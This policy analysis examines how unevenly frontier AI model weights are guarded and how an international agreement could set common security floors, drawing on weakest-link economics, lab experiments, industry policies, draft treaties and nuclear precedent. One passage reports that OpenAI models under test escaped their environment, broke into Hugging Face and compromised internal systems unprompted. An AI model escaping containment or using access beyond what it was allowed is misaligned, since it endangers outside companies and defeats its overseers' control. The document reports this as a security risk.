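Take four holders that each have a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a year and a fifth that has a 30 per cent chance. Nobody has measured these risks for real holders, and the figures serve only to show how the formula behaves. The chance of at least one theft in a year is

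1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.70 = 35.4 per cent.

The table compares three ways of reducing it. The five-year column assumes that the annual risks stay the same.

| Change | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 89% |
| The four strong holders become perfectly secure | 30.0% | 83% |
| The weak holder halves its risk to 15% | 21.6% | 70% |
| The weak holder reaches 2% | 9.6% | 40% |

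Making the four stronger sites perfectly secure, which no one knows how to do, would cut the overall annual risk by about five percentage points. Halving the risk at the weak site would cut it by nearly fourteen.

Cutting the weak holder's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.92 points, only modestly more than the 0.66 points from the same cut at a strong holder. The weak holder dominates mainly because it has so many more points to cut. Its improvements may also be cheaper. Going from 30 to 15 per cent might take prompt software updates and fewer people with access, while going from 2 per cent to 1 might take defences against state intelligence agencies. If halving the risk cost the same everywhere, money spent on the weak holder would lower the total risk 21 times as much as money spent on a strong one.

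Economists call an arrangement like this a "weaker link". Contributions above the lowest one still help everybody, but with diminishing returns as they rise further above it. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) applies the idea to countries trying to keep out foreign plants and animals.

The number of holders also matters, unlike on Anarchia. Varian found that under a strict weakest-link rule, adding agents changes reliability only if their costs vary, because a newcomer may then have the highest costs. When thefts are independent, even identical newcomers add risk. Five holders at 2 per cent each have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one theft in a year, and ten have an 18.3 per cent chance. Twenty-two such holders would be slightly more likely to suffer at least one theft than the original five with their one weak member.

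A security floor can therefore look strict and still leave a lot of risk. To keep the chance of any theft in five years below 10 per cent, each of five equally secure holders would have to keep its annual risk to about 1 in 240, and each of twenty to about 1 in 950. Reducing the number of sites that keep frontier weights may be easier than getting the risk at each down to 1 in 950.

### Choosy thieves, shared suppliers and old models

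Independence is a fair assumption for some thefts, such as those by a disgruntled employee, who steals from his own employer whatever the security is like elsewhere. But an intelligence service can compare targets and choose among them, which makes this a true weakest-link problem again. If the service has the resources for one serious attempt a year and always picks the softest holder, the annual risk in the example is 30 per cent, and nothing the four strong holders do will change it.

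That freedom also makes repairs less effective than the table suggests. The strong holders' risk may be as low as 2 per cent partly because thieves have an easier target. If the weak holder improves and the thieves spread their attention, all five might end up at 4 per cent. The combined risk would then be 18.5 per cent instead of 9.6, which is still only about half the original risk.

Varian briefly considers an attacker who can respond to the defence. Each unit of effort has a cost for the attacker, who gains if the system fails, and the chance of failure depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If the defender has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the attacker has the higher ratio, the defender has to defend as hard as it can and the attacker keeps trying. A halt on development tends to favour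 the attacker, because stolen weights keep their value for longer and so justify more effort to steal them. Holders of the weights would also gain from a longer-lasting agreement, but those that put a low value on it might not think the extra defence worth the expense.

Holders can also fail together. Several might rent computers from the same cloud company or run their models on the same software, so that one flaw exposes them all. Suppose that five holders each have a 2 per cent risk of their own, and that there is also a 5 per cent chance each year of thieves getting in through a common supplier. The total is

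1 − 0.95 × 0.98⁵ = 14.1 per cent,

and 5 per cent would remain even if every holder's own defences were perfect. An agreement would do well to treat that supplier as a sixth holder, with duties of its own.

Sharing a supplier can also reduce the risk. If the 2 per cent risk at each of the five holders came entirely from one shared flaw, the chance of any theft would be 2 per cent rather than 9.6 per cent, because there would be one possible failure instead of five. The thief might then get all five models at once, but for most purposes he needs only the best one. A very secure shared system could therefore be safer than five separate, moderately secure ones.

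The formula also treats every model as an equal prize. A thief gains only what he could not have downloaded, so one rough way to weight each holder is to multiply its risk by the number of months its best model is ahead of the best open-weight one. If the four strong holders are six months ahead and the weak one is one month ahead, the expected losses are

4 × 0.02 × 6 = 0.48 months for the strong holders together, and
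0.30 × 1 = 0.30 months for the weak one.

The strong holders now account for most of the danger, although each is fifteen times harder to rob than the weak one. The weak holder accounts for more than they do once its model is over 1.6 months ahead of theirs. Months are a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. If the parties mainly fear one particular ability, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, the danger depends on whether a model has that ability.

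These weights can change over time. If an agreement licenses further development, the leading companies may move so far ahead that the models of a holder with weak security hardly matter. Under a halt, a laggard might catch up to the permitted limit, and its poor security would then endanger the agreement as much as anyone else's.

### Minimum-effort games in the laboratory

Even when everyone would be better off with high security, each party has to trust the others to provide it. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this kind of trust in an experiment that they published in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes how it worked. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each then received, in dollars,

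0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

In groups of 14 to 16, the students began with widely differing efforts but quickly lowered them, and within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing 1. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96 per cent were choosing 7. When effort carried a cost again, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds. In fixed pairs playing for the same payoffs, 90 per cent of players reached 7 within seven rounds. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

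Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of similar experiments. The table shows each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
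| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Much of the sharp drop from two players to three comes from the same multiplication as in the theft formula. Suppose a player considers only efforts of 7 and 1, and thinks each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of choosing 7. With the payoffs above, 7 is the better bet only if the chance that *all* the others choose it is more than one-half. That chance is 90 per cent with one partner but only 23 per cent (0.9¹⁴) with fourteen, so a sensible player in a group of fifteen chooses 1, even though he thinks each of the others will probably choose 7.

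Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, got more hopeful results. When people contributed in turn, they behaved much as the theory predicts, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. When they chose simultaneously, they moved only part of the way towards the ideal outcome. This fits Varian's conclusion that acting in turn removes the worse equilibria. States that could see one another's security improve step by step would have an advantage over the students in Texas, though a government may not want its rivals to see its security in that much detail.

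Weber found another way to help large groups. Five groups that started with twelve players all failed. He then started other groups with two players and added newcomers on a schedule everyone knew, until there were twelve. Several groups whose newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds kept their effort above the minimum, some of them at 7, but every group whose newcomers had not seen those results fell to 1. An AI agreement could copy this by starting with the United States and China, as the MIRI draft does with its Executive Council, and admitting other holders' governments once they could see a record of good security.

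Games played by students for a few dollars are limited evidence about governments, which can talk and sign contracts and have far more at stake. Talking may help less than hoped, since Weber notes that large groups struggle even when they can communicate. The students failed even though they all had identical payoffs, so their trouble was uncertainty about one another. States also want different things, so an agreement would face both that uncertainty and the conflicts of interest in Varian's model.

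When Arno Riedl, an economist at Maastricht University, and his co-authors let players choose whom to interact with, groups reached the best outcome whatever their size. Players who made a high effort excluded those who made a low one, and the excluded players learned to make more effort. An excluded player can no longer harm the others in the game, but a state expelled from an agreement can still weaken the other parties' security if it keeps its copy of the weights.

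An AI agreement may have fewer players than signatories. Only governments with frontier weights in their territory have a level of security to choose, and there are currently few of them. A government that can order all its companies to meet one standard counts as a single player, even if it has a dozen companies and a thief could target any of them.

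## How unevenly frontier weights are guarded now

In late 2026, a few US companies own most of the closed models worth stealing, and Chinese companies own most of the rest. It is hard to establish how well these companies guard their models, because describing the defences in detail would help thieves. Outsiders have to rely on company policies, informal estimates by security specialists, and news of breaches.

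### Who has copies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the strongest closed models, and Meta and xAI also train large models in the United States. Some of the most sensitive weights belong to models that few outsiders can use. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 online essay, lists other models that developers keep for their own use. These include versions without safeguards, which testers use to find out what a model can do, and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief who stole a version without safeguards would not have to remove them before misusing it. Developers may never fully evaluate some of these models because they don't plan to release them.

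Thieves would still gain something by stealing a model from one of these companies instead of downloading an open-weight one. The UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking tasks for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. But closed models improved a lot in those four months. Two from April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen.

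Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so they have less to guard. Alibaba is an exception because it keeps its most powerful model closed. Even weights that a company plans to publish can still be stolen between the end of training and the release.

Companies that did not train a model may also hold copies of its weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run other developers' models in their data centres, and Amazon has offered Anthropic's models from sites in Europe and Asia. A country can therefore have frontier weights within its borders without having a frontier developer. American policy may create more such countries. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* describes two federal programmes, the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica, that will finance AI projects abroad. The institute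 supports both but wants new security guarantees added. Developers do not usually publish a list of the sites that hold their weights, so outsiders can't count the holders.

Governments have copies too. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A classified network there may protect weights better than any company does, though outsiders can't check. A government that only tests models doesn't need a copy, since it can query them on the developer's servers.

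### What American developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies that have published policies on dangerous capabilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that protecting weights is one element the policies share. The twelve include all five American developers named above, along with Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. They do not include France's Mistral or any Chinese company.

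The promises vary in strength. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of company policies, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states. It promised to do so by the time its models could dramatically speed up AI progress, but the reviewer found this hard to believe without a more detailed plan. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, the level meant to stop routine state operations, and only for much more capable models. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and critics have accused it of retreating from an earlier commitment to pause development when its safeguards fall behind.

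### What outsiders think of their security

RAND's 2024 report described what each security level requires but did not publish a score for each company. Several people who know the industry have made their own estimates. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few had started on SL4 and some were still much lower. She added that researchers sometimes kept weights on their own laptops.

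By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees but not a capable state. Anthropic had gone further in places. It allowed only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure, and it limited how fast data could leave its network. SL4 would require that limit to be built into hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot lift it.

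If these estimates are right, the leading companies have gained perhaps half a level in two years. None of the three comes from a published audit, and Thiergart stressed that hers was informal.

RAND's newer work is consistent with slow progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorted protections for training know-how into levels and suggested that most frontier developers might already follow the practices at the lower ones. Some measures at the top two levels might be impossible without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts and concluded that neither companies nor governments had yet put "systematic, sustainable practices" in place. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and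 would profit from their recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias.

Anthropic makes some of the most detailed promises, but it had three lapses in the spring of 2026. A badly configured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it. Anthropic then accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic began the limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident shows that a developer's own defences may not help if an intruder can use a supplier's access.

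The broadest comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades their safety practices in general. Seven experts assessed nine developers on evidence collected up to early June. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grade for safety frameworks, the category that includes how the company handles the risks it has identified.

| Developer | Home country | Overall | Safety frameworks |
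|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | China | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | D− |
| xAI | United States | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers weight security. A company could guard its models well and still get an F for publishing nothing about its safety work. The grades are still a reason not to treat unevenness as a difference between countries, since the United States, China and Europe each have a company with a failing grade.

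Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that needs some caution, scores 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments. The companies averaged 17 per cent on weight security, against 62 per cent on adversarial testing. Anthropic scored highest on weight security, at 75 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Scores like these depend on what companies disclose, so a zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing about its weight security.

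### Chinese developers and rented computers

Much less is public about security at Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, though it credited Z.ai with some useful incident-response arrangements. DeepSeek has since published its policy on releasing weights.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz discovered that DeepSeek had left a database containing secret keys and users' chat histories open to the internet. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. The lapse was basic, but it came soon after the company had become famous, and it is weak evidence of how DeepSeek protects unreleased weights today.

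The Chinese government may be helping its leading companies with security, or may have its own access to their systems, or both. An American negotiator would have little public evidence on either question. A Chinese negotiator could at least read the American companies' policies, but could not tell whether the companies follow them.

Companies that host models are another weak point. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that in the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. The breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. In the second breach, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider.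 Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributes the first breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money.

Nobody has reported that the intruders got frontier weights. Notion, one of the customers affected, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models. Investors had valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July, so it could afford good security. If a developer trusted a host like this with a closed model, the host's defences would matter as much as the developer's.

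### When the intruder is a model

A holder's own models can also threaten its security. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google and Meta later confirmed that some of their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. A model that can get into its developer's research computers might also be able to copy weights from them or leave an opening for a human thief.

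OpenAI described its response in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Isolation during training should also hinder outside thieves, but a model on sale can't be fully isolated because customers have to be able to reach the machines that run it. These statements about OpenAI's security are its own and should be treated as unconfirmed until an outsider has tested them.

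### The record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two leaks that RAND counted, of models from Meta and Mistral, don't contradict this, because they seem to have come from people with legitimate access rather than from a break-in. No confirmed theft of frontier weights appears to have become public in 2026 either. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview was able to use the model, and the copying that US agencies alleged in September was distillation.

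Thieves have certainly taken things other than weights. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of many ways the Chinese leadership acquires American technology.

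The absence of recorded weight thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, since an owner may never notice a theft. Ladish argued that most state attacks go undetected, citing leaked National Security Agency target lists containing many names that never appear in public reports of hacking. A victim that does notice may not have to tell anyone. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it has led to death or injury. Even the break-in at Hugging Face may not have met any legal definition of a reportable incident, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A government that learns of a theft through its own spying may also keep quiet to protect its source.

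A short calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a thief has taken frontier weights, and that the public would hear of only one such theft in ten. After hearing nothing, the estimate should fall to

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) = 18.4 per cent.

If nine thefts in ten became public, the same lack of public reports would lower the probability to 2.4 per cent. Both starting figures are invented, but any low rate of disclosure gives a similar result.

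Distillation is slightly better evidence that Chinese companies do not have the weights. A company that already had an American model's weights would have little reason to question that model through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Chinese models also remain months behind American ones. An intelligence service could still have a stolen model and use it without sharing it with the companies.

### The SL5 Task Force

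Nobody claims to have reached SL5, the level meant to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. The main group working towards it is the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025. Its technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to commit to using it.

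Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of the group's standard in March 2026. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft begins with measures such as secure buildings and better chips because they take the longest to arrange.

Some of what the standard needs does not exist yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the features that keep other software out of a model's memory depend on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor might get around them. Chipmakers also generally do not design these features to withstand physical tampering. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether links between distant data centres can be secured against a state. It treats misaligned models as a form of insider threat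 but defers measures against them to a later version.

The timetable may be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that, on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. At that point a stolen model would be worth far more, and the strongest defences might still be a year away.

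### The gap between the best and the worst

The best-defended companies seem to be at about SL3, with a few measures from SL4. In May 2025, Thiergart said that some frontier laboratories were much lower, but she did not name them. If the worst of them is now at SL2, the known gap is about one level. The actual gap could easily be wider, because so little is public about Chinese companies, overseas data centres and government sites.

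How much a one-level gap matters depends on the thief. A criminal gang that would fail at SL3 might succeed at SL2, so whether a gang or a terrorist group ever gets a model could depend on the least secure holder. A leading intelligence service can probably defeat both levels. Bringing every holder up to the standard of today's best companies would protect an agreement from criminals but leave it exposed to any powerful government that wanted to defect.

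### What Americans want their government to do

Market pressure is unlikely to take companies as far as SL5. Ladish guessed that reaching it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put a company that paid at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to companies as a business decision.

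Other American proposals differ in how much they would require. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls on the NSA to offer voluntary help in detecting threats to developers and to the data centres that hold their weights. It also calls on the government to run a small trial of highly secure computing for finished models. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues rated a national policy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, goes further and would put independent examiners inside the companies. It would give federal agencies six months to publish a scale of hazards and the safeguards required at each level.

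In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four ways of organising efforts to secure frontier AI.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
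| Security conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with some government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, since none of the four existed for AI. Only one of them, mandatory standards, would cover every high-risk developer and aim to stop attacks by states. Voluntary help of the kind IAPS proposes might improve security at the companies that accept it, but the least secure company could decline.

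The Trump administration has begun to intervene, mostly out of public view. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures while members of Congress criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". By October it had what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, but it had not published the rules. Conner could not establish which models the rules covered or whether they prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until the rules are public, other countries cannot tell whether the United States requires its laboratories to meet any security standard.

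## Common security floors: what every holder would have to do

With a common floor, each party would know the minimum security the others had promised to enforce, and would no longer have to guess at private arrangements between a government and its companies. Negotiators would have to decide which models the floor covers, which attackers it should stop, how much detail to prescribe, who may change the rules, and what happens after a breach.

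### From an attacker to a rule

Most proposals choose which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them, because inspectors can measure it and it roughly tracks ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. For weight security, the rule also has to bind everyone who stores a copy of a model, not only the company that trained it.

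The cost of a security floor depends largely on which attackers it must stop. SL4 costs more than SL3 because it has to stop states as well as criminals. If the agreement requires only "adequate" security, each holder can decide which attackers to ignore.

A floor can prescribe specific security measures or the results that holders must achieve. Mitch and colleagues found both approaches in the American regimes they studied. The payment card industry gives shops and banks detailed instructions for testing their networks and controlling access to them. Federal rules for chemical facilities listed 18 results, such as deterring theft, and let each facility choose how to achieve them. A university with dangerous chemicals in one building could control access to just that building, while a more rigid rule might have required a fence around the whole campus.

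Prescribed measures are easier to follow and to check than rules about results, but holders may tick off the list without thinking about what it omits. Rules about results need a regulator who can judge every holder's plan, and two regulators may disagree about what is good enough, which is a serious drawback between rival states. American and Chinese officials could probably agree on whether a data centre has a hardware limit on outgoing data, but they might argue for months about whether it is secure against a state. However, a detailed public list of measures would help attackers, so the parties might have to keep parts of it confidential.

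The wording of a required result matters too. Mitch and colleagues suggest one for AI, which is to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing model weights. Taken literally, this would make every successful theft a breach of the rule, however careful the holder had been. Varian's work on liability supports penalising carelessness instead. A rule could require defences that withstand a set number of weeks of attack by expert testers posing as a state agency.

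### A floor that rises with the model

Mitch and colleagues describe a hypothetical regime for American developers that would both prescribe security measures and require certain results. The measures would correspond roughly to SL3, and the results roughly to SL3 and SL4.

| Operations used in training | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | Plan for both prescribed measures and results, with defences against states; undergo regular audits and break-in tests by government experts |
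| 10^23 to 10^26 | Plan for the prescribed measures; undergo a yearly audit |
| Below 10^23 | Register the model, take the prescribed measures and certify its own compliance |

Fixed thresholds like these weaken as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10^26 model in two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and would face only the middle tier's rules. The same ability would drop into the bottom tier after

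ln(10^26 ÷ 10^23) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years.

Grades based on what a model can do would avoid this. The ones below are hypothetical, but the security levels are RAND's.

| Most capable model at the site | Level required |
|---|---|
| No more capable than the best open-weight model | SL2 |
| More capable than that, but not especially dangerous | SL3 |
| Gives substantial help with major cyberattacks or biological weapons | SL4 |
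| Can do most AI research without people | SL5 |

Suppose a leading developer sells a model that could help with major cyberattacks and has an unreleased one that can do most AI research. Its defences are at SL3, with a few measures from SL4. To keep selling the first model, it would have to complete SL4. The research model would require SL5, which nobody has reached, so the security floor would also limit development. The developer would have to stop running that model and either erase the weights or lock an encrypted copy away offline.

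A second-tier developer has a closed model slightly better than anything people can download, and its defences are at SL2. It would have to reach SL3, for instance by giving fewer people access and keeping weights off laptops. But it could comply more cheaply by publishing the model, which would leave it nothing to guard. A floor without limits on open release could therefore lead developers to publish dangerous models. If the developer's next model might fall into the SL4 grade, it also needs SL4 defences in place before training finishes, because a thief can steal a partly trained model.

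A company that only hosts other developers' models would still need SL4 at every site with a copy of the leading developer's model. It might prefer to host only open-weight models, or to keep the closed model in a single well-defended data centre. The regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch applies to developers, so it would affect hosts mainly through the developer's security plan. An international floor would do better to bind hosts directly, since a host may be in a different country from the developer.

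If the second-tier developer ignored the rules, under the American sketch it would first get a plan for correcting its failings, with 30 days for critical ones and perhaps 90 for moderate ones. If it still did nothing, fines for a critical violation would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with $1 billion in revenue would reach that limit after two days, and one with $50 billion after 198 days. After that, further delay would not increase the fine, so the regulator's power to suspend training or sales would matter more. A suspension does not protect the copies that a company already has, so the regulator would also need the power to order the company to lock them away or move them to a safer site.

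### Weight security in draft treaties

None of the fifteen articles in the appendix to the MIRI draft sets a security standard for developers' weights. Scher and colleagues place an explicit duty to "maintain robust security practices" only on the technical body that would oversee training. That body would need such practices because it could demand copies of the models it monitors, including finished ones, and so become a holder itself. Its inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site. Under another article, parties would not get access to models they had not trained unless the owner agreed. But the technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. A final text should make clear that this information does not include weights.

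Some of the rules for chips would protect weights indirectly. The technical body could make owners consolidate their chips at fewer monitored sites, which would leave fewer places where a model could be stolen. Physical security against chip theft would also hinder anyone breaking in to steal weights, though it would not stop a hacker from copying them.

Another appendix recommends that governments preparing for an agreement improve security at AI projects, to keep models from terrorists and rogue states, but this would not bind anyone. The omission makes sense because the draft assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above their proposed cap by mid-2025, and many already had open weights. The missing article would be a serious gap in an agreement that began with more dangerous closed models.

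The draft's rules on breaches would also need work. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that parties take protective action, which can include military force. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the MIRI text, has a fifteen-member council that decides most matters by majority. A great power with a careless laboratory could then be outvoted, which would make the floor easier to enforce but would also make that power less willing to sign.

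Scholefield and colleagues include weight security in their proposed conditional AI safety treaty. Any developer with a model above a compute threshold would have to undergo an information-security audit, which accredited private firms could carry out. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause its development. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models.

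The proposal does not specify an attacker or a security level, so an auditor would not know what counts as a pass. Scholefield and colleagues allow private auditors partly because other high-risk industries use them, and partly because security audits seem less likely than tests of models to expose sensitive information. The second reason is doubtful for defences against states, because an auditor who can judge whether a site would withstand a foreign intelligence service has learned a lot of information that would be useful to that service.

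Barnett and colleagues' list of measures for a halt includes both implementing weight security and verifying it, with a separate entry for protecting training know-how. They give inspections of safety and security practices the same middle grade for readiness as weight security. Their paper catalogues what governments would need but does not specify a level of protection.

### Floors in European and Californian law

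The EU has come closer than these drafts to a working floor. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply.

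Under the code, each developer that signs sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the developer expects. The minimum is therefore close to SL3, and whether the goal goes higher depends on which attackers the developer expects. The code also lists measures, such as encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of the devices that hold them, but allows alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

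The code exempts a model if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. For other models, the security duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A developer can therefore end its duties by publishing, which is also a weakness of the hypothetical floor.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act if they put their models on the European market. The Act may not cover a model that a foreign laboratory uses only internally, even though that model could be the one most worth stealing. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

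California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The company may redact details that would endanger its security if published. If it violates its published policy, the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

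SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by following its own weak policy. Disclosure might still shame companies into doing better, and it lets outsiders compare their policies. But a foreign government could not rely on the law for assurance that Californian laboratories are well protected against theft.

### How states agreed to guard nuclear material

The closest international precedent is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, took effect in 1987 and now has more than 160 parties. It divides material into three categories by type and amount. The table gives the limits for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and the protection each category needs when stored during international transport.

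| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Protection in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Everything in Category II, plus vetted staff and guards in close contact with a response force |
| II | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | Constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few, controlled entrances |
| III | Between 15 g and 500 g | Between 15 g and 1 kg | Controlled access |

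The strictest category, Category I, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, a quarter of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) rough figure for one bomb. The margin helps because a thief might combine material from several thefts. An AI floor could include a similar margin by requiring the stronger defences before a model reaches a dangerous level, which would also allow for errors in testing.

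The original convention set these levels only for international transport and let each government decide how to guard material at home. Parties may not export or import nuclear material without assurances that it will be protected at the required level on the way. They must also make theft of the material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover missing material.

An amendment adopted in 2005 extended the convention to material in domestic use and storage, and to nuclear facilities. Each party must now set up a system of protection, with laws and a competent authority to enforce them. It must also apply twelve principles, including graded protection, several layers of defence and plans for emergencies. But these principles apply only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and each party bases its defences on its own assessment of the threat. The amendment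 took almost eleven years to get enough ratifications and entered into force in May 2016.

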